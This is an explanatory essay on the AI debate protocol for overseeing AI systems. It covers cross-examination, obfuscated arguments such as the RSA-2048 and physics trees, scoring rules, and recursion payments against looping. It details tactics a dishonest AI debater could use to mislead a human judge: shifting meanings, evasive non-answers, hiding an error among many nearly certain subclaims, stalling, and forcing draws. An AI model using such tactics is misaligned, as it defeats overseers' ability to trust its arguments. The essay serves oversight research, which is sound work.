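Two debaters disagree about whether a map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries, laid out according to a short rule, can be colored with three colors so that no two neighbors match. A valid coloring would prove that it can, but would be far too long to write down. Suppose no such coloring exists, and the dishonest debater claims one does. In an ordinary debate, this debater can choose colors as the debate goes along, so that the two countries under discussion always differ. Saved copies of the debater can't do this, because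 they don't know which border the debate has reached. If the copies answer consistently, their answers amount to one fixed coloring, which must give the same color to both sides of at least one border. The honest debater points to such a border, and the judge only has to check the colors of those two countries.

The result depends on the strong assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, so the honest one can find the bad border or the bad step. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a post from July 2020, lists debate with cross-examination separately from plain debate, but notes that even plain debate can solve a smaller class of problems if nobody assumes optimal play. By the end of that year, Barnes and Christiano had come to think that the assumption mattered a great deal in practice. They had never expected unlimited debaters, but they had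 hoped that AI systems would have clever internal shortcuts that served the same purpose. They concluded that if the debaters are limited, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing resources. Debate can then solve only problems in a class called MA, in which someone writes out a proof of moderate length and the judge checks it using some random choices.

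The argument also depends on the honest debater knowing what the opponent's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues justified this by saying that the two debaters are copies of the same model. A commenter objected that two copies needn't know the same things. If you and a copy of you raced to solve separate puzzles, neither of you would know much about the other's. Someone replied that the idea was to share the model's internal activity during the debate as well as its trained parameters, so that the two debaters would be something like two outputs of one system. The replier had less doubt about this detail than about whether anything in this direction would work at all.

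"Cross-examination" has since acquired another meaning. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a debate in which one side writes out an entire computation, including every intermediate value, and the other side points to one mistake. The judge reads the location of the alleged mistake, then checks the value written there against the two values it depends on. For a computation with *s* elementary steps, the judge reads about log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or 33 bits for a billion steps.

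Debaters can't change the meaning of a step in this kind of debate, because its value is written down before anyone attacks it. But the transcript is as long as the computation. A saved copy can commit a debater to values that nobody has written down, which is what extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Apart from some technical allowances, the debates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues study still cover only PSPACE, but they show that the judge can decide them by reading very little.

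### Standing in for a copy of a person

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues designed two games meant to give people the same incentives.

One game allows backtracking. If debater A asks B what an earlier claim meant and the answer isn't what A expected, the debate goes back to the round in which B made the claim. B confirms what the answer will be, and they replay the debate from there, with A free to choose a different line of attack. If a debate reaches the end without going back, both debaters have correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, which is as good as if both had committed to their answers in advance.

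Backtracking works only between people who cooperate to some extent. They have to explain what they mean in advance, or they will keep surprising each other. A debater who expects to lose must also not drag the debate out forever by backtracking repeatedly.

The other game has teams of two. The partners, A\* and B\*, leave the room while A and B debate. A and B can write as many notes as they like about what they mean, which both of them can see and the judge can't. If A suspects that B has adapted an answer to the current state of the debate, A can challenge it:

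1. B\* comes back and sees the debate and the notes only up to the claim that A asked about, then answers the same question.
2. A\* comes back and sees the whole debate, the question and both answers, without names on them.
3. A\* guesses which answer came from B\*. If the guess is right, team A wins the whole debate.

If B has been honest and written clear notes, the two answers should look alike and A\* can only guess which is B's. If B has changed the meaning of a claim to escape an attack, B's answer will look suspiciously convenient next to B\*'s. In 2019 the team had not yet tried this. A year later, Barnes and Christiano described a simpler version in which the partner sees the debate only up to the original statement and then answers the opponent's questions directly.

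Readers of the 2019 write-up soon found ways to abuse the guessing game. A\* can guess right half the time by tossing a coin, and the rules don't specify what happens after a wrong guess. If a wrong guess loses the debate, any team with less than an even chance of convincing the judge should make a challenge, and a dishonest team that would otherwise win one debate in ten would win five in ten. If a wrong guess has no penalty, the same team would win 55% of the time. Both figures are too high if judges are supposed to be right more than 90% of the time. One commenter called this a fatal flaw and argued that a team that makes a challenge without good reason should have almost no chance of winning by it.

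A challenge also lets A\* read the whole debate so far. A team in difficulty could use a challenge just to bring its partner up to date, hoping both will then settle on the same way out. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team could use it early so that the honest team couldn't issue one.

One commenter proposed a simpler rule in which A asks a yes-or-no question, B and B\* both answer it, and A wins outright if the answers differ. This removes the need for A\*, and coin tossing no longer helps. The same commenter then noticed that A can ask a question so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest people might well answer it differently, such as whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound. If such a question divides an honest team one time in five, a dishonest debater who may ask five of them wins about two debates in three.

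Others in the discussion pointed out that B and B\* could agree to answer "yes" to everything. The rules could counter this by randomly reversing questions, so that one partner has to say whether the animal is a dog and the other whether it is not. Or A could word the question so that a "yes" from B helps A's case. Yes-or-no questions also reveal less than open ones. A person comparing two open answers can see that "dog" and "canine" mean the same thing, and notice when a small difference in wording matters.

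A commenter objected that B\* could try to predict how the debate would continue after the original claim and give the answer B would need by then. A saved copy of an AI debater could do the same, and the wording of the question might help it. If asked whether the iceberg includes its air, the copy could tell that the opponent has noticed the ambiguity, even if it couldn't tell which half of the argument is under attack.

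### Answers that commit to nothing

A copy can also refuse to pick a reading. Asked whether some claim C is true, it might reply that C is framed in the wrong way and that calling it true or false would not be quite right. Barnes and colleagues answer that a debater who wouldn't affirm C may not use C later to support an argument, and if they try, the opponent can show the judge what the copy said. To get anywhere, the debater must eventually make specific claims, and must be willing to affirm them beforehand. If the copies reject both readings of "displacement", the honest debater can rephrase the question to meet their complaints and, if they still won't answer, show the judge that they are being evasive.

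This relies heavily on the judge. A dishonest debater who has declined to affirm C will later say something close to C instead of repeating it word for word, and the judge has to decide whether it is the same claim, which brings back the problem of ambiguity. Declining to affirm a claim is also sometimes honest. A commenter gave the example of "Are viruses alive?", where understanding the biology mostly means giving up on a yes or no answer. An honest debater who says this loses the use of the claim just as a dishonest one does, though they may not need it. The team was hopeful about the rule but thought a dishonest strategy might still beat it, probably through some mixture of evasion and inconsistency.

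Philosophers of argument were writing rules of this kind decades before anyone proposed AI debate. Hamblin (1970), in *Fallacies*, gave each speaker in a formal dialogue a "commitment store", a public list of the statements they have accepted, whether or not they believe them. In one of his systems, a statement also enters the listener's store unless the listener promptly objects, much as recursive debate treats an unchallenged claim as true. Walton and Krabbe (1995), in *Commitment in Dialogue*, set out when speakers may retract a commitment and what else they must then give up. In Prakken's (2005) *Coherence and flexibility in dialogue games for argumentation*, every move replies to a particular earlier one, and the rules can also require a reply to change who is currently winning. The debater who answered a question about uneven ice by raising a new question would have broken such a rule.

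These rules would stop a debater from denying an earlier statement or wandering off the point, but they do less about the iceberg. Debater A never retracts "Its displacement increases", so the sentence stays in the commitment store. A stays committed to the sentence but can give it a true reading whenever one is needed. Walton and Krabbe did allow for hidden commitments that a dialogue can bring to light. With a human speaker, this means asking, and by then the speaker knows why the question has come up and may tailor the answer.

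Barnes and colleagues also worried about training AI debaters. A dishonest debater does best if its copies all give the same answer and its opponent can't predict that answer, but the opponent is a copy of the same model. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Teammates can't coordinate in secret. If they would both settle on rock, the other team can work this out and play paper, and if each picks at random, they match only one time in three.

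The team thought that such a game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, and that training might therefore produce strange or unstable behavior. An honest debater does better, because its copies can agree on what they meant and lose nothing if the opponent predicts it. But training begins with debaters who are not yet honest, and if the judge only distinguishes perfect honesty from everything else, a debater gains nothing by lying a little less. One commenter was more optimistic, arguing that the more blatant of two liars will usually get caught first, which rewards the other for lying less. This depends on judges not giving the debate to whoever catches a slip on an irrelevant point.

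There is little evidence that cross-examination works in human debates. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it seemed to help in practice, but supported this only with worked cases like the iceberg. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists cross-examination among debate protocols that all fall short in some way. One of its open problems is how to bring counterarguments, and perhaps cross-examination, back into a newer protocol that omits them.

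Even when cross-examination fixes the meaning of every claim, the honest debater still has to know which claim is false. In the iceberg debate they do, because they understand how things float. But a dishonest debater can also build an argument in which every word is clear and one step is wrong, without either debater knowing which step it is.

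## Splitting a false claim into many nearly certain parts: RSA-2048 and the physics argument trees

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a remedy for every dishonest tactic they had listed except hiding an error that neither debater can locate. They called an argument with such an error an obfuscated argument.

Cross-examination doesn't help here because it works by getting a debater to reveal what they meant, and this debater has no hidden meaning to reveal. A saved copy of the dishonest debater will clearly and consistently affirm every part of the argument, and it doesn't know where the error is either.

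### A factor that nobody can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number. RSA Security made it by multiplying two large primes, kept the primes secret, and for some years offered $200,000 to anyone who could find them. A computer can confirm in moments that the number isn't prime, without finding its factors. One way is to use Fermat's rule that if N is a prime larger than 2, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This shows that 15 is not prime without revealing its factors, 3 and 5.

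Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. The honest debater says it does, because a reliable test shows that it isn't prime, and supports this with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says it doesn't and offers two subclaims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The dishonest debater picks X so that the two subclaims look equally likely. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but not which. If they could always tell which side of X a factor was on, they could keep narrowing the range and find the factor in about a thousand questions.

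(The example needs a small repair. One of the secret primes lies below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other above it, so whichever X the dishonest debater picks, an alert opponent can name a false subclaim. The dishonest debater can avoid this by pointing out, correctly, that any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and then splitting only that range.)

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that some step must be wrong but they can't say which. If the debaters keep expanding either argument, they will reach a statement that one of them calls correct and the other calls probably correct. That statement is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one, so the judge would have to check a great many statements to notice the difference.

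Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would trouble a real debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that checking a primality test is much easier than factoring. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, but failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists.

A more familiar example comes from physics. An engineer who sees plans for a machine that runs forever without fuel knows from the conservation of energy that it won't work. But if the plans contain two hundred weights, magnets and levers, the engineer may need weeks to find the force that the inventor got wrong.

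### Exactly one false claim in four

Barnes and Christiano also show how to hide an error in formal logic, starting from any false claim F. The expression A ⇒ F means "if A, then F" and is false only when A is true and F is false.

The dishonest debater chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true and defends F with the subclaims A and A ⇒ F, which together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of the subclaims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

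In the next round, the dishonest debater repeats this with two new statements, B and C, each with an even chance of being true. They defend A with B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. They defend A ⇒ F with C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). Exactly one of these four subclaims is false.

| The facts | The only false subclaim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false, B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
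| A is true, C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of 1/4, so each subclaim is 75% likely to be true.

This works for any claim G at any depth. The debater picks a new statement B and replaces G with B ⇒ G and (B ⇒ G) ⇒ G. If G is true, both of these are true. If G is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends only on whether B is true.

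A judge would be suspicious of formulas like these. In natural language, the dishonest debater uses subclaims that an honest debater might make, and they look much less suspicious.

### Ten splits and 1,024 leaves

Ten rounds of two-way splits give 1,024 leaves, as many as five rounds with four subclaims each. Any one leaf is 99.9% likely to be true, and an honest debater who again has to guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one. With twenty rounds of two-way splits, that chance falls below one in a million.

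The dishonest debater writes only ten splits, one per round, because the debate follows a single path. To be sure of finding the error, the honest debater would have to write out and check the whole tree. A judge who checked leaves in random order would need about 512 checks on average to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) defines the obfuscated arguments problem by this imbalance: a dishonest debater using a strategy that takes little computation can force an honest one to solve an intractable problem to win.

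The honest debater's chances improve if the argument contains many errors. Suppose a dishonest debater's count is too high because of *k* separate errors, spread evenly over the range. Halving the range leaves *k*/2 errors in each half, so the honest debater can pick either half without knowing where the errors are. After about log₂(*k*) halvings, each piece contains about one error, and the honest debater has to guess which half contains it. With 1,024 leaves and 16 errors, either choice works in the first four rounds and the last six are guesses, so a random path ends at a false leaf with probability 1/64.

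Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge may be able to trust only arguments whose flaws the debaters would find by recursing at random. These include small arguments and large ones that are robust, meaning that the conclusion is correct unless many of the parts are false.

### Splitting that hides nothing

Splitting a claim into many parts does no harm if the opponent knows which part is false. Suppose the dishonest debater defends the claim that there are 9 primes up to 20 by listing all twenty numbers and marking each one as prime or not. The honest debater points to the wrong entry, and the judge checks one number. With a list of a million entries, the honest debater would take longer to find the error but could still do it, and the judge would still check only one number.

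Splits do harm when nobody knows which part is false, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists modifying debate to avoid such splits as an area of active research.

A dishonest debater benefits from not knowing where its error is. The two debaters are normally copies of the same model, so if the dishonest one knew, the honest one probably would too.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes the result as a draw, because neither side can find a flaw in the other's argument. A draw is enough to spoil the training, since a system that can always get one by lying has little reason to tell the truth.

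### The physics trees

Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published trees for three of the questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In each tree, the dishonest answers to the subquestions are supposed to imply the dishonest answer to the question above. The researchers saw no easier way to find the flaw than checking every node. At the early branch points, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the flaw.

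The meta-question lets a debater dispute whether the subclaims support the answer. This doesn't help against a well-built obfuscated argument, in which the subclaims do support the answer but one of them is false.

Honest arguments can also be long and ruined by a single false part, so a judge can't pick out the dishonest ones by that shape. The researchers drew trees of honest arguments for comparison. In two of them, they had expanded less than half of the tree and already had around 30 nodes. In another, about three icebergs, they had written more than 20 nodes and reached a leaf in only one branch. A complete honest argument for a puzzle from a popular physics book might therefore need sixty claims or more. If a judge is 99% sure of each of sixty claims, and the doubts are independent, the judge can be only about 55% sure that all of them are true.

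The debaters also hardly disagreed about the leaves. In the honest trees of about 30 nodes, the largest gap between their probabilities for a leaf was roughly 100% against 96%. A judge would often have to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Finding that such a leaf is true only slightly favors the debater who gave it 100% over the one who gave it 96%. A debate visits only one leaf, and it would take seventeen like this to favor the honest debater by two to one.

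The researchers also considered whether a judge could spot an argument that doesn't match the debater's real reasons for believing the answer, but honest arguments often don't match either. An expert may see the answer immediately because of concepts and instincts built up over years, and in a debate has to replace these with steps a layperson can follow. The researchers thought experts are justified in being 90% confident much more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would make a layperson 90% confident.

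One commenter proposed that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The person who replied agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that the honest debater could defend the accusation. Someone who has done many physics problems may correctly sense that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, but be unable to prove it.

These trees are good evidence that such arguments exist but weak evidence about how often they would win. When the same commenter asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically," with the caveat that AI systems might be good at this tactic even if people aren't. In free-text debates, the team found it less clear that the tactic was worth using, because a dishonest debater already had so many other options.

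The honest debaters may also have relied too much on chains of reasoning. If a conclusion depends on five steps, each 90% likely to be right, it has a 59% chance of holding. If it needs only three of five independent pieces of evidence, each also 90% likely to be right, the chance is 99%, and a dishonest debater would have to corrupt several pieces. But for many questions nobody has five independent pieces of evidence.

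The problem also affects iterated amplification, a related proposal in which people train an AI by breaking hard questions into easier ones for copies of the AI to answer. There, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a breakdown that includes questions the model can't answer. People can't always tell such a breakdown from a good one without expanding the whole tree of questions.

### Limiting the length, or writing everything down

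Capping the number of subclaims per round, the simplest rule against splitting, doesn't prevent it. The 2019 rules allowed at most four, but even two per round are enough to hide an error among a thousand leaves.

A cap on the whole tree would work better. With at most 16 leaves, an honest debater guessing at random would find the false one in at least one debate out of 16, and could check every leaf if the rules allowed it. But this cap would also rule out the honest arguments about icebergs, even though those arguments were about short puzzles that the team had chosen because an expert could reliably get them right.

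Another commenter suggested that both debaters write their complete arguments before the debate, in language the judge can understand, and read each other's. During the debate they would quote short passages from the opponent's text. If the honest debater said that a passage had no support, the dishonest one would have to quote the sentences that supported it.

The reply was that this works, and is close to how debate might run in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down in full. A tree with ten levels of two-way splits has about a thousand leaves, which an AI system could easily write out, but one with thirty levels has about a billion. Recursion was meant to let the judge rely on arguments of that size without anyone writing them out.

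Barnes and Christiano also point out that debaters who can write out and check every step hardly need a complicated debate. Both could submit their entire arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for flaws.

### Scoring stated probabilities

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument believes that each step is very probably right, so the rules have to let debaters state probabilities. Irving and colleagues proposed a similar rule in 2018 for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence. Debaters would state how confident they were in each point, and an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated that confidence.

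Awarding the win to whoever gives the better answer rewards exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. When the claim turns out to be true, the dishonest debater's number looks better, so they win 98% of the time. A system trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate.

Barnes and Christiano fix this with a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters their best expected score when they state the probabilities they actually believe. Their rule is logarithmic and compares the probabilities that the two debaters gave to the actual outcome.

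- If the claim is true, the dishonest debater gains log₂(0.9999 / 0.98), or about 0.03 bits.
- If the claim is false, the dishonest debater loses log₂(0.02 / 0.0001), or about 7.64 bits.

The dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100 but loses about 0.12 bits per claim on average, because 0.98 × 0.03 − 0.02 × 7.64 is about −0.12. Training has to reward the average score rather than the number of wins.

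Scoring rules penalize overclaiming, but they are much weaker against an error hidden among 1,024 leaves. If both debaters give each leaf a 99.9% chance of being true, they get identical scores on the leaf. If the dishonest debater instead says 99.9999%, they lose only about 0.008 bits on average, one-fifteenth of the loss in the 98% example. Nearly all of that loss comes from the roughly one debate in a thousand that ends at the false leaf, so a system in training would rarely be penalized for exaggerating.

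### Conditioning on earlier answers

In the RSA-2048 debate, separate probabilities also leave out the most important thing the honest debater knows, which is that the two subclaims can't both be true. The debater would give each a 50% chance, and a judge who multiplied these would get a 25% chance that both are true.

Barnes and Christiano therefore have both debaters answer each question assuming that its author's answers to the earlier questions are correct. This is called conditioning. The honest debater now gives "no factor below X" a 50% chance and, assuming there is none below, gives "no factor above X" a 0% chance. Multiplying these gives 0%, as it should.

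This turns a vague doubt about both subclaims into a specific disagreement about one, which the debaters can argue over. But the judge must decide that subclaim while assuming something that may be false. If the debate narrows the range to a single number and the judge tests whether it divides RSA-2048, the answer will almost always be no, as the dishonest debater claimed. The researchers included both scoring rules and conditioning in their latest protocol and said it still didn't solve the problem.

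### Asking about a number with known factors

In 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* modeled the problem formally and suggested a new kind of challenge. In the model, a debater has learned shortcuts that answer certain questions in one step. The human judge can't check these answers directly, and the shortcuts sometimes return "I don't know."

Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each using a shortcut that would take another 1,000 steps to spell out for a human. The full version has a million steps. A debate with two levels needs only 2,000. The debater writes its own 1,000 steps, and the opponent picks one. The debater spells that one out, and the opponent picks a step from it for the judge to check. But suppose the shortcut returns "I don't know" for each of the first 1,000 steps, and the debater makes up answers, exactly one of which is wrong. To find it,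 the opponent has to spell out all 1,000, which takes a million steps.

The proposal lets the opponent test whether the debater can answer questions of this kind. In the factoring case, the test would work as follows.

1. The debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims to know that none of them contains a factor.
2. The opponent secretly picks two primes and multiplies them to make a new number.
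3. The opponent asks a fresh copy of the debater, which hasn't seen the debate so far, whether the new number has a factor in a certain interval.
4. If the copy gets this wrong, the opponent can continue the debate about the new number, whose factors it knows. If the copy gets it right, the opponent has to pick a step from the original argument.

The new question has a trapdoor, a hidden solution that makes it easy for whoever wrote it and hard for everyone else. The proposal works only if the opponent can write such questions and the copy can't tell them from the questions that come up in real debates. If the new numbers look different, the copy can say it doesn't know about those and still claim to know about RSA-2048.

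The post gives a counterexample based on the proof-of-work puzzles that Bitcoin miners solve. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into output that looks random. Given a string *x*, the puzzle is to find a string *w* such that hashing the two together gives an output of a required form, such as one that starts with many zeros. The opponent can't write such a puzzle already knowing a solution, because finding one is as hard for the opponent as for anyone else.

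The trapdoor works again if the task is changed slightly, to finding a *w* whose hash is *x*. The opponent can then choose *w* first and present its hash as *x*, which looks random. The approach therefore seems to need a problem whose output the opponent can choose freely.

Another fix in the post is to restrict debate to problems where planting a solution would always be possible, by requiring each problem to come up about as often as its reverse. But debaters could then face problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. For example, a computer can quickly tell whether a network contains a path of at most a given length between two points, but nobody knows an efficient method for the reverse, which is telling whether it contains a longer path that visits no point twice.

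A reader asked why the fresh copy wouldn't just say "I don't know." The reply was that that answer would count against the debater only if someone could show that the planted and real questions are about equally hard, and that "we don't know how to make this particular protocol go through." Some of the same researchers then turned to prover–estimator debate, in which one debater must estimate a probability for every subclaim.

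Another commenter was more hopeful that judges could learn to recognise where obfuscation is possible. An obfuscated argument has to spread its error thinly over many leaves, which is easy with prime factors but may often be hard. A reply distinguished obfuscation from a milder problem with requests for the best of something, where a debater offers the best answer it has found and knows that more work might turn up a better one. In most such cases the opponent can win if it gets more time, and the researchers could check whether the verdict changes depending on which debater gets more. Extra time doesn't help in the same way with factoring, because there is a very wide gap between having nothing and having the factor.

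### What later experiments tested

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) looked for obfuscated arguments in free-text debates about reading questions and did not find them to be a significant problem. This is not very surprising, because the debaters could quote evidence from the passage, so a false claim about a story would usually conflict with some sentence that the opponent could find. The paper suggests checking whether the problem appears in future debates on harder questions.

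In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models in prover–estimator debate, a method designed partly to deal with obfuscation. But they also used reading questions that a person with basic comprehension skills could answer.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) argues that obfuscation matters in philosophy at least as much as elsewhere, and partly for this reason its human ratings include one for clarity. A clarity rating might catch an argument that is hard to follow, but each claim in the physics trees is easy to follow.

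None of these experiments used a question like RSA-2048, where debaters can be sure an answer is wrong but unable to find the error.

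## Asking the same question again: never-ending recursion and payments to recurse

An honest debater who knows where the error is can still fail to reach it, because they don't always choose which branch the debate follows. The 2019 rules let the dishonest debater pick the branch, as a deliberately hard test. A more even rule has each debater propose a branch and picks one by coin toss. Barnes and Christiano saw that a dishonest debater could then ask the same question every time they had control, a tactic they called looping, so that the debate went on indefinitely without reaching anything the judge could understand.

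Suppose the honest debater in the ice cube debate wants to reach a leaf about how much water 100 grams of floating ice displaces. Whenever the dishonest debater wins the toss, they choose the subquestion "What happens to the water level when floating ice melts?", the question the debate began with. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the question is clear and means the same thing every time. The meta-question doesn't help either, because a debater who has lost the toss can't take the debate there.

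A circular argument can have the same effect as one that keeps producing new subclaims forever. For example, a debater might argue that the level rises because there is more water below the rim, and that there must be more water below the rim because the level rises. If the circle is short, the honest debater can point to it, since the judge sees the whole path. If it is longer than the transcript, nobody can show it to the judge.

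### Waiting for the coin

Barnes and Christiano give no figures for looping, so the numbers here are only illustrative. In this example, the honest debater needs five steps to reach a leaf, a fair coin decides who chooses in each round, and the dishonest debater loops whenever possible. The honest debater then has to win five tosses in total if a repeated question only wastes a round, but five in a row if it sends the debate back to the start.

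| | A repeated question wastes one round | A repeated question restarts the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of rounds to reach a leaf | 10 | 62 |
| No leaf within 10 rounds | 38% | 89% |
| No leaf within 20 rounds | 0.6% | 75% |

A larger depth budget is enough to handle wasted rounds but does little about restarts. With ten steps to a leaf instead of five, a debate takes 20 rounds on average when rounds are wasted and 2,046 when it restarts.

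A ban on repeated questions would need someone to decide when two questions are the same, and a dishonest debater can reword the question each time. The ban could also block an honest debater who needs the same fact in two branches.

### Recursion payments

Barnes and Christiano chose to charge for control instead. Their rule works as follows.

1. At the end of each round, both debaters state whether they are willing to pay a small part of their score to choose the next branch.
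2. If neither is willing, the debate ends.
3. If only one is willing, that debater pays and chooses.
4. If both are willing, a random draw selects one of them, who pays and chooses.

Barnes explained the reasoning to Filan. The debaters, unlike the judge, know which alleged mistake is real. An honest debater can pay to recurse several times, reach a clear flaw, and recoup all the payments by winning there. A dishonest debater who keeps paying never finds such a flaw, because there isn't one.

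For example, suppose the honest debater loses 0.1 bits with each choice under the logarithmic scoring rule, or half a bit over five steps. If, at the leaf, the dishonest debater has given a false claim a 99% chance of being true and the honest one has given it 1%, the honest debater gains log₂(0.99 / 0.01), or about 6.6 bits.

Instead of paying to recurse on a circular argument, the honest debater can also give a competing answer and let the other side pay to defend the circular argument, or pay to recurse on their own argument if it ends in a claim the judge can check. If neither side has such an argument and neither pays, the judge is left with two unsupported answers, which is effectively a draw.

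Payments don't take control away from a dishonest debater who is willing to pay every time, because that debater still wins half the tosses. In the illustration where a repeated question restarts the debate, reaching a leaf still takes 62 rounds on average, and the honest debater pays in about 31 of them instead of five. Looping therefore raises the honest debater's costs too, and the rule relies on the prize at the leaf being large enough to cover them.

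### A price that suits both debaters

The honest debater's gain can be tiny. In the honest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano drew for the physics problems, the largest disagreement over a leaf was about 100% versus 96%. If the claim is true, the honest debater gains log₂(1 / 0.96), or about 0.06 bits. Over six levels, each payment must stay below about 0.01 bits, or the honest debater will lose more in payments than they gain from being right.

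This assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9% (100% would risk an infinite penalty) and the judge wrongly rejects the true claim one time in a hundred. The honest debater's average gain falls to about 0.004 bits, which leaves less than 0.001 bits per payment. If the judge is wrong one time in fifty, the honest debater loses on average even with no payment for choosing a branch. This is why the researchers' figure of at least 99% confidence for the judge matters.

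A payment of 0.01 bits per round barely deters a dishonest debater with a lot to lose. It would lose one bit over a hundred pointless rounds, but 6.6 bits on a false leaf like the one above. If running out of rounds counts as a draw worth zero, the dishonest debater should keep recursing until the rounds run out.

Both conditions can hold together if the budget is long enough. Suppose an honest debater needs six rounds to reach a leaf worth *g* bits, and the budget is twelve rounds. The payment per round must be less than *g*/6. The dishonest debater has to waste at least seven rounds to keep the honest one from the leaf, so the payment must be more than *g*/7 to make this unprofitable. Any payment in that narrow range works, but only for that value of *g*. The same payment has to cover leaves worth 0.06 bits and leaves worth 6.6 bits, since nobody knows at the start of a debate which it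 will reach. With a payment of 0.01 bits, wasting rounds to escape a loss of 6.6 bits is unprofitable only if it takes more than about 660 rounds.

The payment could grow with the size of the disagreement, but then a debater could raise the opponent's payment for choosing a branch by exaggerating. Barnes and Christiano say only that the payment is small and report no comparison of debates with and without it.

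The rules can instead penalize the judge for continuing. In the human debates of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 each time they chose to continue. A well-calibrated judge who is more than about 99.4% sure has less than 0.05 bits left to gain on average, and should stop. The debaters can't keep the debate going because the judge decides when it ends, and they have a reason to be brief because the judge's patience is limited.

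That arrangement suits reading questions, where every round can reveal more of the passage until the judge has seen all of it. In a recursive debate, more rounds help only if they bring the debate closer to a claim the judge can decide. A judge who has to choose the branch can only guess, and a judge who stops early has to rule on a claim that is still too hard.

### What a delay is worth

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists stalling as a possible failure of debate, along with manipulation, collusion and the selective provision of evidence. How much a debater gains from stalling depends on what happens when the budget runs out.

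Under the 2019 rules, the judge decides the last round. If the debate has looped back to the opening question, the judge must answer it with little more information than at the start. The team had picked problems that judges often got wrong, so this would give a dishonest debater an advantage.

The debate could instead end in a draw. Barnes told Filan that the team worried just as much about a dishonest debater forcing a draw as about one winning, because a method that always ends in draws is unusable. She said that without a payment, a debater could at any point recurse on "some random, stupid question" that nobody can settle.

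Counting an unfinished debate as a loss for both sides removes the reward for stalling, but it also hurts honest debaters. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay about how to score debates, quotes an argument for this by the debate researcher Vojtech Kovarik. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise their chance of winning by 5 percentage points but would have a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

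Suppose this debater starts with an even chance of winning, and pointing out the flaw raises it to 55% as long as the judge isn't confused. If a confused judge means a draw, worth half a win, the expected result rises from 50% to 54.5%. If it means both sides lose, the expected result falls to 49.5%, and the debater should keep quiet. But a draw worth half a win also attracts a dishonest debater who would otherwise win one debate in ten, and who can get to 50% by confusing the judge every time.

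A rule could also make whoever paid for the last unfinished branch lose. This punishes a debater who loops until the debate ends. But it can also punish an honest debater who paid for the last branch and ended one round short of the leaf because the other side had wasted the earlier rounds.

Payments don't help an honest debater who doesn't know which branch to recurse on. In one of the 2019 debates, Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther. The dishonest side argued from the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. The honest side was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't point to the flaw, so it had no branch worth paying for. The team also thought that cross-examination might create new ways to force a draw. It planned to look for dishonest strategies that forced draws and then change the rules to remove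 them.

In debates between people, backtracking takes the place of saved copies. It gives a losing debater another way to stall, so the team had to rely on its debaters' good faith. Charging debaters to backtrack would discourage stalling but would also penalize honest debaters. For example, Barnes and Christiano noted that in one branch of the honest argument about three icebergs, the honest side would need to go back and rebuild its case around all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air. The stalling loophole wouldn't exist in training, but it makes the human tests harder to interpret.

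### Objecting just in case

A losing debater can also keep a debate going by raising objections that will probably fail, which cost nothing under the 2019 rules.

Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning when the opponent raises a false objection. Because judges make mistakes, the objection would succeed 15% of the time if challenged, leaving the honest debater with an 85% chance. Conceding would leave them with 88%, so they should concede, and the false objection raises the dishonest debater's chance from 10% to 12%. If judges took concessions more seriously, so that conceding left the honest debater with only 70%, the honest debater should challenge, and the dishonest debater's chance would rise to 15%.

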